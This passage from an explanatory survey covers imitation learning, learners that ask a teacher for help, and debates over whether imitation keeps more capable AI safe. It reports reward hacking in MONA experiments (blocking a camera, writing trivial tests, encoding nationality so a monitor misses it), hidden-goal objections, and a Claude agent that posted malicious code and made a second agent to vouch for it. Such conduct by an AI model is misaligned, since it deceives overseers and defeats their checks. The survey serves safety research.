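The robot calls the teacher if either number exceeds its threshold. The risk test detects familiar but delicate moments, such as fitting a ring over a peg, when the robot may fail even if the networks agree. The teacher keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to the teacher's and the risk has fallen below a stricter threshold. This prevents control from passing back and forth.

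The user sets a budget for calls instead of setting the thresholds directly. With a budget of 1 per cent, software sets each threshold so that 1 per cent of the states the robot has already visited exceed it. In a simulated ring-and-peg task, novelty triggered calls on 1.15 per cent of steps and risk on 0.79 per cent. The call rate stays close to the budget only while the robot keeps encountering similar states. After a move to a new kitchen, most states might exceed the novelty threshold, and the robot would call almost continuously.

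After training, the robot completed the ring-and-peg task by itself in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 when a person had decided when to step in and 24 for behaviour cloning. Without either the novelty test or the risk test, it completed 49. On a physical surgical robot that had to route a cable around four pegs, the method succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts alone and in all 15 with help, though 15 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18 per cent. These tests used the same task and setting as training, so they are evidence about policy-induced shift rather than environment shift.

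A robot can also detect unfamiliar states before it reaches them, when stopping can still prevent a mistake. *SAFARI* (Di Palo and Johns, 2020) uses a world model to predict the states the policy is about to reach. A second network, trained to remove noise from the teacher's states, then reconstructs each predicted state. It reconstructs unfamiliar states badly, so a large error makes the robot stop, or request a demonstration if it is still in training.

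### Asking when the possible teachers disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, consider a learner that gets one attempt, with no resets. The learner keeps a list of hypotheses about the teacher's policy and updates their probabilities whenever the teacher acts. At each step, it takes the most probable hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. It asks the teacher with the remaining probability.

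| | Upper rack | Lower rack | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 90% | 10% | – |
| Hypothesis B | 80% | 20% | – |
| Hypothesis C | 30% | 70% | – |
| Learner | 30% | 10% | 60% |

As long as the hypotheses in use include the correct model of the teacher, the learner is never more likely to take an action on its own than the teacher would be to take it. If the teacher would never put a knife in the rack, the learner won't do so on its own either. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of the learner asking for help tends to zero over time, and that events that are very unlikely when the teacher acts remain unlikely when the learner acts.

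In one toy example, the learner recommends restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The learner has about half a million hypotheses. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked the teacher about 487 times per run, and no client left. Those questions covered roughly 4 per cent of the clients' requests, since most steps involved no request.

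The proven limits are far weaker than this result. The first theorem limits the sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities. In the example, that sum cannot exceed 32,768 anyway, but the theorem's limit is above 10⁵⁰ if all the hypotheses start out equally probable. The limit on unlikely events improves slowly, roughly with the cube of a logarithm. The true teacher also has to be on the list of hypotheses, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic when the teacher is a person.

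### Avoiding mistakes that cannot be undone

A reinforcement learning agent usually learns what an action does by trying it. This doesn't work when a mistake could be irreparable, for example if one of two untried buttons starts the dishwasher and the other floods the kitchen. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that must avoid such mistakes and can ask a teacher what to do.

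Their first result is that, without a limit on how complicated the teacher's policy can be, a learner that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the teacher never would. The proof divides the possible states into many small regions, each with its own right action. The learner learns nothing about the others by asking in one, so it has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but a thousand guesses with a 1 per cent risk each leave a 0.004 per cent chance of avoiding disaster.

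The positive result adds two assumptions. The teacher's policy must belong to a class simple enough to learn, and advice must carry over between similar states. The second assumption means that using the right action for one state in another adds risk of at most a constant times the distance between the states. For example, if the constant is 0.001 per millimetre, using advice about a plate 3 millimetres away adds at most 0.3 percentage points of risk.

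The learner normally follows the policies that have best predicted the teacher's actions. It asks for help at occasional random steps, to improve these predictions, and whenever the teacher has never recommended the proposed action in a nearby state. The learner makes few mistakes because its predictions improve, and asking when no nearby state supports an action keeps each mistake small. As the number of steps grows, both the total added risk and the share of steps on which the learner asks for help tend to zero.

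Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to learners that must also earn reward, when a mistake can permanently cut off good states. Leaving out constants, the number of questions over T steps grows as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Over a million steps, this is about 32,000 questions for n = 1, 530,000 for n = 10 and 930,000 for n = 100. A robot that sees through a camera would be asking almost all the time. Starting from existing demonstrations could reduce the number considerably, but Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

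### Confident errors

All these methods depend on detecting unfamiliar situations, but a learner can be wrong without any sign of it. In one version of Freeway, the expert took the same action in every training state. Networks trained on those demonstrations all learned to repeat it, so they never disagreed and the learner never stopped. Networks that have learned to rely on the same misleading cue, such as the camera's viewpoint, could also agree on the wrong action.

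The change may also leave the states looking normal. When Goel and colleagues shoved the BipedalWalker figure once at the start of an attempt, the later states resembled those in training, so their rule did not narrow the gap between the agent and the expert.

Similar problems affect large robot policies. *SAFE* is a detector that predicts failure from the internal activations of a vision-language-action model. *SAFECAST* (2026) points out that such a detector may warn late or not at all after the scene or instruction changes if developers set its threshold using only familiar conditions. It therefore also trains the detector on altered scenes and instructions. This made detection more reliable than SAFE's under changed conditions, and altering both together helped more than altering either alone. A detector trained in simulation and then calibrated on runs of a physical robot also beat one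 trained on more expensive real-world data.

Plaut and colleagues assume in their theory that the learner can measure the distance between states perfectly. They compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has yet built.

### Too many questions

A cautious learner can interrupt so often that it saves the teacher no work. Hoque and colleagues measure the teacher's burden as the number of interruptions multiplied by the time per interruption, including the delay in switching tasks. With a switching delay of 30 seconds, twenty interruptions of one second each take up over ten minutes, while five of ten seconds each take up just over three.

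In one study, ten people played a card-matching game while supervising three simulated robots. SafeDAgger, an older method, calls for help when it predicts that the robot's action will differ too much from the teacher's. LazyDAgger modifies it to make each intervention longer.

| Method | Interruptions | Tasks completed by the robots | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
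| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

The robots using the method that interrupted most also completed the fewest tasks, so asking more often does not necessarily make a learner more reliable. When people instead watched all three robots and decided when to step in, the robots completed 5.1 tasks, and the people had no time for the card game.

### When stopping is dangerous

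A robot vacuum cleaner can safely stop almost anywhere, unlike a car in the fast lane. The soundness requirement in SeqRejectron's main theorem does not reflect this difference, because it does not include harm that occurs after the learner stops. A robot could therefore fully satisfy the requirement even if it froze while a plate was sliding out of its gripper.

Goel and colleagues therefore also analyse a version that counts losses over the whole attempt, including those after the expert takes over. This version assumes that the expert can take over at any moment without adding to the losses. A human driver who has been reading needs several seconds to take over, and an owner may be asleep. Even an instant handover can come too late. In one version of Space Invaders, handing over late led to worse results than never handing over.

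Designers therefore need to plan what the learner does while it waits. The kitchen robot might lower the plate to the nearest clear surface, and the car might slow down and pull over. These fallback actions need their own demonstrations and tests, because the learner will use them in the conditions it knows least about.

### When the teacher does not know either

The expert in the SeqRejectron experiments had trained in both the familiar and the changed environments, so the learner always handed over to a competent expert. But a real owner may be seeing the new dishwasher for the first time. Hoque and colleagues also note that people can give unreliable feedback in states they would not have got into themselves, because they cannot easily tell what the right behaviour would be.

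Plaut and colleagues' guarantees only compare the learner's risk with the teacher's, so they do not protect against an unsafe teacher. If the teacher has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a learner with a 31 per cent chance does well by their measure. They suggest that if developers cannot find a teacher who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the system for that task. Before relying on a learner that asks for help, developers should test the people who will answer, in the new conditions and with as little warning as the learner will give them.

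## Whether imitation is a safe way to build systems more capable than their teachers

A teacher cannot correct a learner's mistakes or answer its questions about things the teacher doesn't understand. This becomes a general problem if AI systems grow more capable than the people who train them. One proposal is to train such systems only to imitate people, since a good copy of a person should not do anything drastically worse than a person would. Critics doubt that an imitator would keep acting as a person would in new situations, and that developers would stop at imitation when further training would make the system more useful.

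### The case for imitation

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, consider the worst outcome, in which an AI system gains total control over humanity and then causes or allows human extinction. No human has ever had such control, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A system that did both would be easy to tell apart from a human, and training an imitator consists of removing such differences. Cohen and Hutter therefore think anyone who predicts this outcome has to justify every step by which training would fail.

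The safety argument for imitation applies only to systems trained purely to imitate, and even a faithful imitator might lie, steal or start wars, because people do. Cohen and Hutter consider reinforcement learning agents that plan far ahead dangerous, because training makes them as competent as possible instead of as human-like as possible. They want regulators to treat the two kinds of system differently.

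An imitator could still outdo its teachers by working faster or in many copies at once. But no human has ever had a million copies, so human history is weaker evidence about what a group like that would do.

### Hidden goals and other objections

Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, most of which suppose that part of the learner acquires a goal of its own. In the best-known version, which they adapt from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, a hidden agent inside the network imitates people well during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursues its own goal after deployment.

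Cohen and Hutter reply, first, that the hidden agent would have to believe its choices affect the world after the current training step. Nothing in imitation training requires this belief, because a part that only helps with predictions can treat the world as ending when the prediction is complete. Second, they argue that the agent's only useful decision during training is to let the imitation through. A constant "yes" would do that equally well, so training should gradually put the agent's parameters to better use.

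They admit that the second reply is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's design and gets more complicated if the agent and the imitation share parameters. The first reply depends on which beliefs are simplest for a network to acquire, and they offer no experiments on this. In experiments by Højmark and colleagues, o3 models did act on what they had learned about their graders, but those models had been trained with reinforcement learning.

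Another objection, from David Krueger, is that "achieve X as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "achieve X as a person would", so a learner might infer the simpler rule from people's behaviour. Cohen and Hutter reply that even very careful human work is easy to distinguish from optimal work. For example, a person who badly wants clean plates doesn't seize the power station to make sure the dishwasher finishes, as an optimal agent might. A rule for the whole data set that described human behaviour in most situations and optimal behaviour in a few would also be needlessly complicated. This reply is strong where there are demonstrations, but weaker in new situations, where the data rule out fewer possibilities.

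The other four objections are more speculative:

| Objection | Cohen and Hutter's reply | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| To imitate people who plan, the learner must be able to plan, so it might plan a takeover | People's planning is far from optimal, and computing a plan inside the network does not carry it out | The learner would carry out harmful plans that people would carry out |
| Predicting well means choosing what to think about, and control over the world would help with that | The part that chooses has never seen its choices affect anything outside the program | As with the hidden agent, the reply depends on which beliefs are simplest to learn |
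| The learner might suspect that distant intelligent beings are producing its data, and copy a harmful "mistake" they planned | This explanation needs everything the ordinary one needs, plus the beings | A dispute about how to measure simplicity |
| The learner might think it is in a story about an AI that takes over, and continue the story | It would write what a human author would write, and no author knows a plan that works | Stories could still encourage lesser harms, as Kutasov and colleagues suspect they did in Claude |

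### Copying can be harder than doing

Paul Christiano, who proposed the objection about distant beings but thought only that it might be right, has also defended imitation. Many safety researchers ignored imitation because a copy of a person seems unable to surpass that person. In the Arbital essay with the star example, Christiano replied that demonstrators can use AI systems themselves. If a mathematician works with ten AI assistants, a learner could imitate what the whole group produces, and the mathematician could then work with ten copies of that learner. Christiano suspected that this approach could use whatever abilities AI has, but called it a big open question.

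Christiano saw the main difficulty elsewhere: imitating someone is often harder than reaching the same goal in another way. A program that multiplies correctly is much simpler than one that multiplies as a person does, with the same pauses and slips. *Mimicry and meeting halfway* therefore turns the remedy from the star example, in which the person demonstrates only what the learner can copy, into a game with three players:

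1. The teacher and the learner each attempt the task.
2. An evaluator, which is another AI system, guesses who made which attempt.
3. The teacher always completes the task but tries to pass for the learner.
4. The learner tries to pass for the teacher and has no other aim.
5. All three adjust to one another and play again.

If the evaluator can recognise success but can no longer tell the learner from the teacher, the learner must be completing the task, because the teacher always does. This holds even though the learner is never rewarded for results in the outside world. If the evaluator can recognise a catastrophic action, it will attribute that action to the learner, so the learner has a reason to avoid it.

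After training, the teacher would take part only occasionally. Software would pause before carrying out the learner's chosen action, and the teacher would choose an action without seeing the learner's. The learner would lose a point if the evaluator then picked out its action, and gain one otherwise.

This approach limits the learner to what it and the teacher can both do in the same way. In Christiano's example, a teacher who can only walk and a learner that can only crawl share no way of moving. The teacher also has to understand what reveals whether an attempt was the teacher's or the learner's, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and the evaluator and learner must stay about equally capable.

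### Imitative generalisation

A model may also learn things its teachers don't know. People can train it only on questions they can answer or check, so it may learn to give the answer a person would give even when it has learned a better one. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, by Beth Barnes and based on work with Christiano, proposes putting what the model has learned into a form people can use.

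In its example, people have labelled photos of dogs, and every husky in them stands on snow. A network could learn that a husky is a large, wolf-like dog or that a husky is a photo with a white lower half. Both rules fit the data, but only the first works for huskies on grass. Instead of training a network on the labels directly, the method searches for written instructions z that maximise

ln P(z) + the sum over all labelled photos of ln P(label | photo, z)

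P(z) is how plausible people find the instructions, and the second probability is how likely a person who follows them is to give the correct label. Models trained on people's judgments estimate both numbers. People then use the best instructions to label some of the photos on grass, and a new model learns from those labels, so no network has to generalize from snow to grass without people's help.

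Enough photos can outweigh people's sense of what is plausible, however. Suppose people find the wolf-like description a thousand times as plausible as the snow rule, a lead of ln 1,000, or 6.9. If the snow rule gives each correct label a probability of 99 per cent and the description gives it 95 per cent, the snow rule gains 0.041 per photo and overtakes the description after 168 photos.

A bigger problem is what form the instructions should take. A written account of everything a vision network knows would be extremely long. The alternative is a network with notes on what each part detects, but a note could mislabel the snow detector as a husky detector. People might notice that this "husky detector" doesn't respond to ears or tails, but it is much less clear how they would check notes about protein folding. Barnes calls the method more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

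### Why developers go beyond imitation

People can't demonstrate a task that is beyond all of them, but they can sometimes check whether a model has done it. For example, a chemist who can't design a certain drug can't show a model how to do it, but a laboratory can test the drugs that the model proposes. The obvious way for a model to surpass its teacher is therefore to train it on the results of its own attempts. Physical Intelligence used this method to train a robot to plug in a cable faster than its demonstrators, and developers train language models on automatically checked answers after the imitation stage.

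Cohen and Hutter's argument does not cover an imitator that is later trained with reinforcement learning. But the KL penalty that keeps a language model close to its imitation policy during this training might preserve some of the imitator's safety.

### Why the penalty may not hold

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, explain why penalising a learner for diverging from an imitator of a person could fail. Suppose the person would never take a certain action. The imitator can't rule this out, so it gives the action a probability of 1 per cent. A learner that also takes the action 1 per cent of the time incurs no penalty, because it matches the imitator exactly. Its KL divergence from the person would be infinite, because the person never takes that action.

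Their main theorem is about an ideal imitator that considers every rule a computer could follow and gives more weight to shorter programs. For each rule that fits the person's past behaviour, there is another that matches it until something unprecedented happens, then selects whatever actions maximize reward. Records of the person's behaviour fit both rules because they don't include that event. If the switch adds L bits to the program, the imitator must give the second rule at least 2⁻ᴸ times the weight of the first.

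A learner trained for reward can wait for such an event and then follow the second rule. This adds at most L bits of KL divergence in total, or about 0.69·L in the units of the penalty formula, however long the learner continues. If L were 100 and the penalty's strength β were 0.1, the total penalty would be at most 6.9 points. A learner that gained one extra point a day by switching would offset this in a week.

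More demonstrations hardly help. As they accumulate, the unprecedented events still to come are more complicated, but the theory shows that the complexity of the simplest such event grows extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous data sets.

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. They trained one copy to play a schoolteacher in a written conversation and used the original model to play the student. The reward measured how positive the student's replies sounded, and an empty reply earned half the maximum reward. They capped the trained copy's KL divergence from the original model at 10 or 20 over the whole conversation.

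With a budget of 20, the schoolteacher learned to say nothing, and the student fell silent too. The first few silences accounted for most of the budget used. After those, more silence was likely under the original model too, so continuing used very little more. The learner with a budget of 10 did the same less consistently. That budget allows behaviour that the original model would produce in roughly one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would keep responding to a student's apologies with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations. Another language model rated the original model's conversations above the trained model's in 85 per cent of comparisons with a budget of 10 and 89 per cent with a budget of 20.

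The experiment supports part of the argument, that an imitator can give too much probability to simple, inhuman behaviour and that reinforcement learning can find this behaviour. It is not evidence that such behaviour would be catastrophic. The theorem assumes an imitator that no real computer could run, and it matters for safety only if getting near-maximal reward requires something dangerous.

This work is compatible with Cohen's defence of imitation, because a person who simply runs the imitator will hardly ever see the rare behaviour, while a learner trained for reward searches for it.

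Cohen and colleagues propose to fix this by measuring the penalty from the cautious imitator in the previous section, which asks for help when it is unsure. Under the assumptions given there, this penalty is at least as strict as one measured from the teacher. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for a large language model.

### Approval from a far-sighted judge

Instead of limiting how far a learner moves from an imitator, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, limit how far ahead training makes it plan. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, the learner maximises only

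immediate reward + the judge's approval

where the approval is a judge's estimate of how useful the action will be later. As in TAMER, the learner ignores future rewards. The aim is to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which early actions set up undeserved rewards for later ones.

In the simplest MONA experiment, an agent on a grid earns 1 point for each block it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the attempt when it detects a block in the hole. If the agent first uses one block to obstruct the camera, it can push both blocks in and earn 2 points. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with a long enough horizon learns to do this. Under MONA, obstructing the camera earns nothing immediately and the judge does not approve of it, so the agent pushes in one block as intended.

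Two other experiments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned a reward for correct tests, whether or not they were thorough. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program would pass. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on thorough tests that it had not seen.

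In the other experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided each case from the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although a monitor found no mention of nationality. The model had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions.

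The monitor probably did not cause this coded language. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid the information in its wording.

The judge has to approve a plan because it looks good in advance, not because of how it turns out. When Farquhar and colleagues instead calculated approval by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task and scoring its decision, the coded language came back. Judging plans in advance also excludes good ones that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which baffled expert Go players before it proved brilliant. MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as flattering the user or writing a program that just lists the expected outputs.

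*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tested MONA with judges that had to learn what to approve. In the camera task, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5 per cent of attempts. The agent trained with MONA never cheated with either a perfect judge or the best learned one, but it did the intended task 99.9 per cent of the time with the perfect judge and only 11.9 per cent with the learned one. These were small pilot runs, so longer training might help. The low success rate is still a serious problem, since no real project has a perfect judge.

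### Strong models with weaker teachers

Researchers can also study the problem directly by making a small language model the teacher of a larger one. In *weak-to-strong training*, the large model learns from labels the small one produced, including the wrong ones. The small model stands in for people who supervise a system more capable than themselves.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports a task on which a model with 1.8 billion parameters reached 83.8 per cent accuracy, and a model with 14 billion reached 93.4 per cent when trained on correct labels. If the larger model reached 90 per cent when trained on the smaller one's labels, it would have closed about two thirds of the gap.

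A student can outperform its teacher because it already knows a lot from earlier training, and because the teacher's random errors don't form a pattern that is easy to learn. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that this can happen in a simplified setting. Systematic errors are more dangerous. If the teacher mislabels every husky on grass, the student can learn to make the same mistake.

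Results since 2025 are mixed. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) that the simple method often left the strong model worse than its weak teachers when the data changed between training and use. Their own method, which learns how much to rely on each of several teachers, did over 30 per cent better than the alternatives under such changes. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5-Turbo failed to learn any mathematical reasoning from weaker models.

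Many newer methods try to decide which labels to trust. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* trains the strong model on its own answers to questions it probably knows and on smoothed versions of the teacher's labels for the rest. *Trust Functions* (2026) estimates, before training begins, how far to trust the teacher, and describes the result as "near-lossless". *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proposes choosing teachers by what the student inherits from them, which makes sense if random errors do less harm than systematic ones.

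In all these experiments, researchers could check the student against correct answers. People supervising a system that knows more than they do would have to decide when to trust its answers without that check.

### Christiano's warning in November 2026

Christiano helped to invent preference training and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he opened a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk for the next year alone nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent. These figures are one expert's personal estimates. He expects better graders to help for a few more generations of models, but in his judgment no single current approach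 has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

The warning is largely about rewarding models for high scores. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports the concern that developers train models to score well rather than to help people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code on GitHub during a safety evaluation. When human maintainers stood in its way, it created a second agent to pose as an ordinary user and vouch for the code. People use such tricks too, so the incident alone does not show whether the agent learned them from human text or from training on results.

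Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that training on results can teach a model to treat safety rules as obstacles whenever breaking them increases its average reward, even after penalties. Testing may not reveal that a model has learned this. Christiano said that models can recognise tests and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

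### Where the two sides disagree

Cohen and Christiano both think powerful systems trained for reward are dangerous. The dispute about imitation is partly over what an imitator does when the demonstrations give no evidence of what to do. Cohen and Hutter expect an advanced imitator to remain recognisably human, while their critics think a hidden goal or a simpler rule could determine its behaviour instead. Experiments on models trained only by imitation would be the most relevant evidence, because reinforcement learning could have produced any hidden goal found in a finished chat model.

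People also disagree about whether imitation can compete with training on results. If people with AI assistants can demonstrate nearly everything that AI can do, developers lose little by relying on imitation. But if copying people takes much more ability than getting the same results, a company that trains on results will have the stronger system first. Christiano told the Toronto audience that the attitude "if I don't do this, someone else will" already pushes developers to keep going.

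Developers who use methods such as MONA have to decide how much performance to give up, and when. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because the harm those systems could do was limited and ordinary monitoring would probably catch their tricks. They expected the trade-off to change as systems became more capable, and it already has if Christiano's estimate for the following year is even roughly right.
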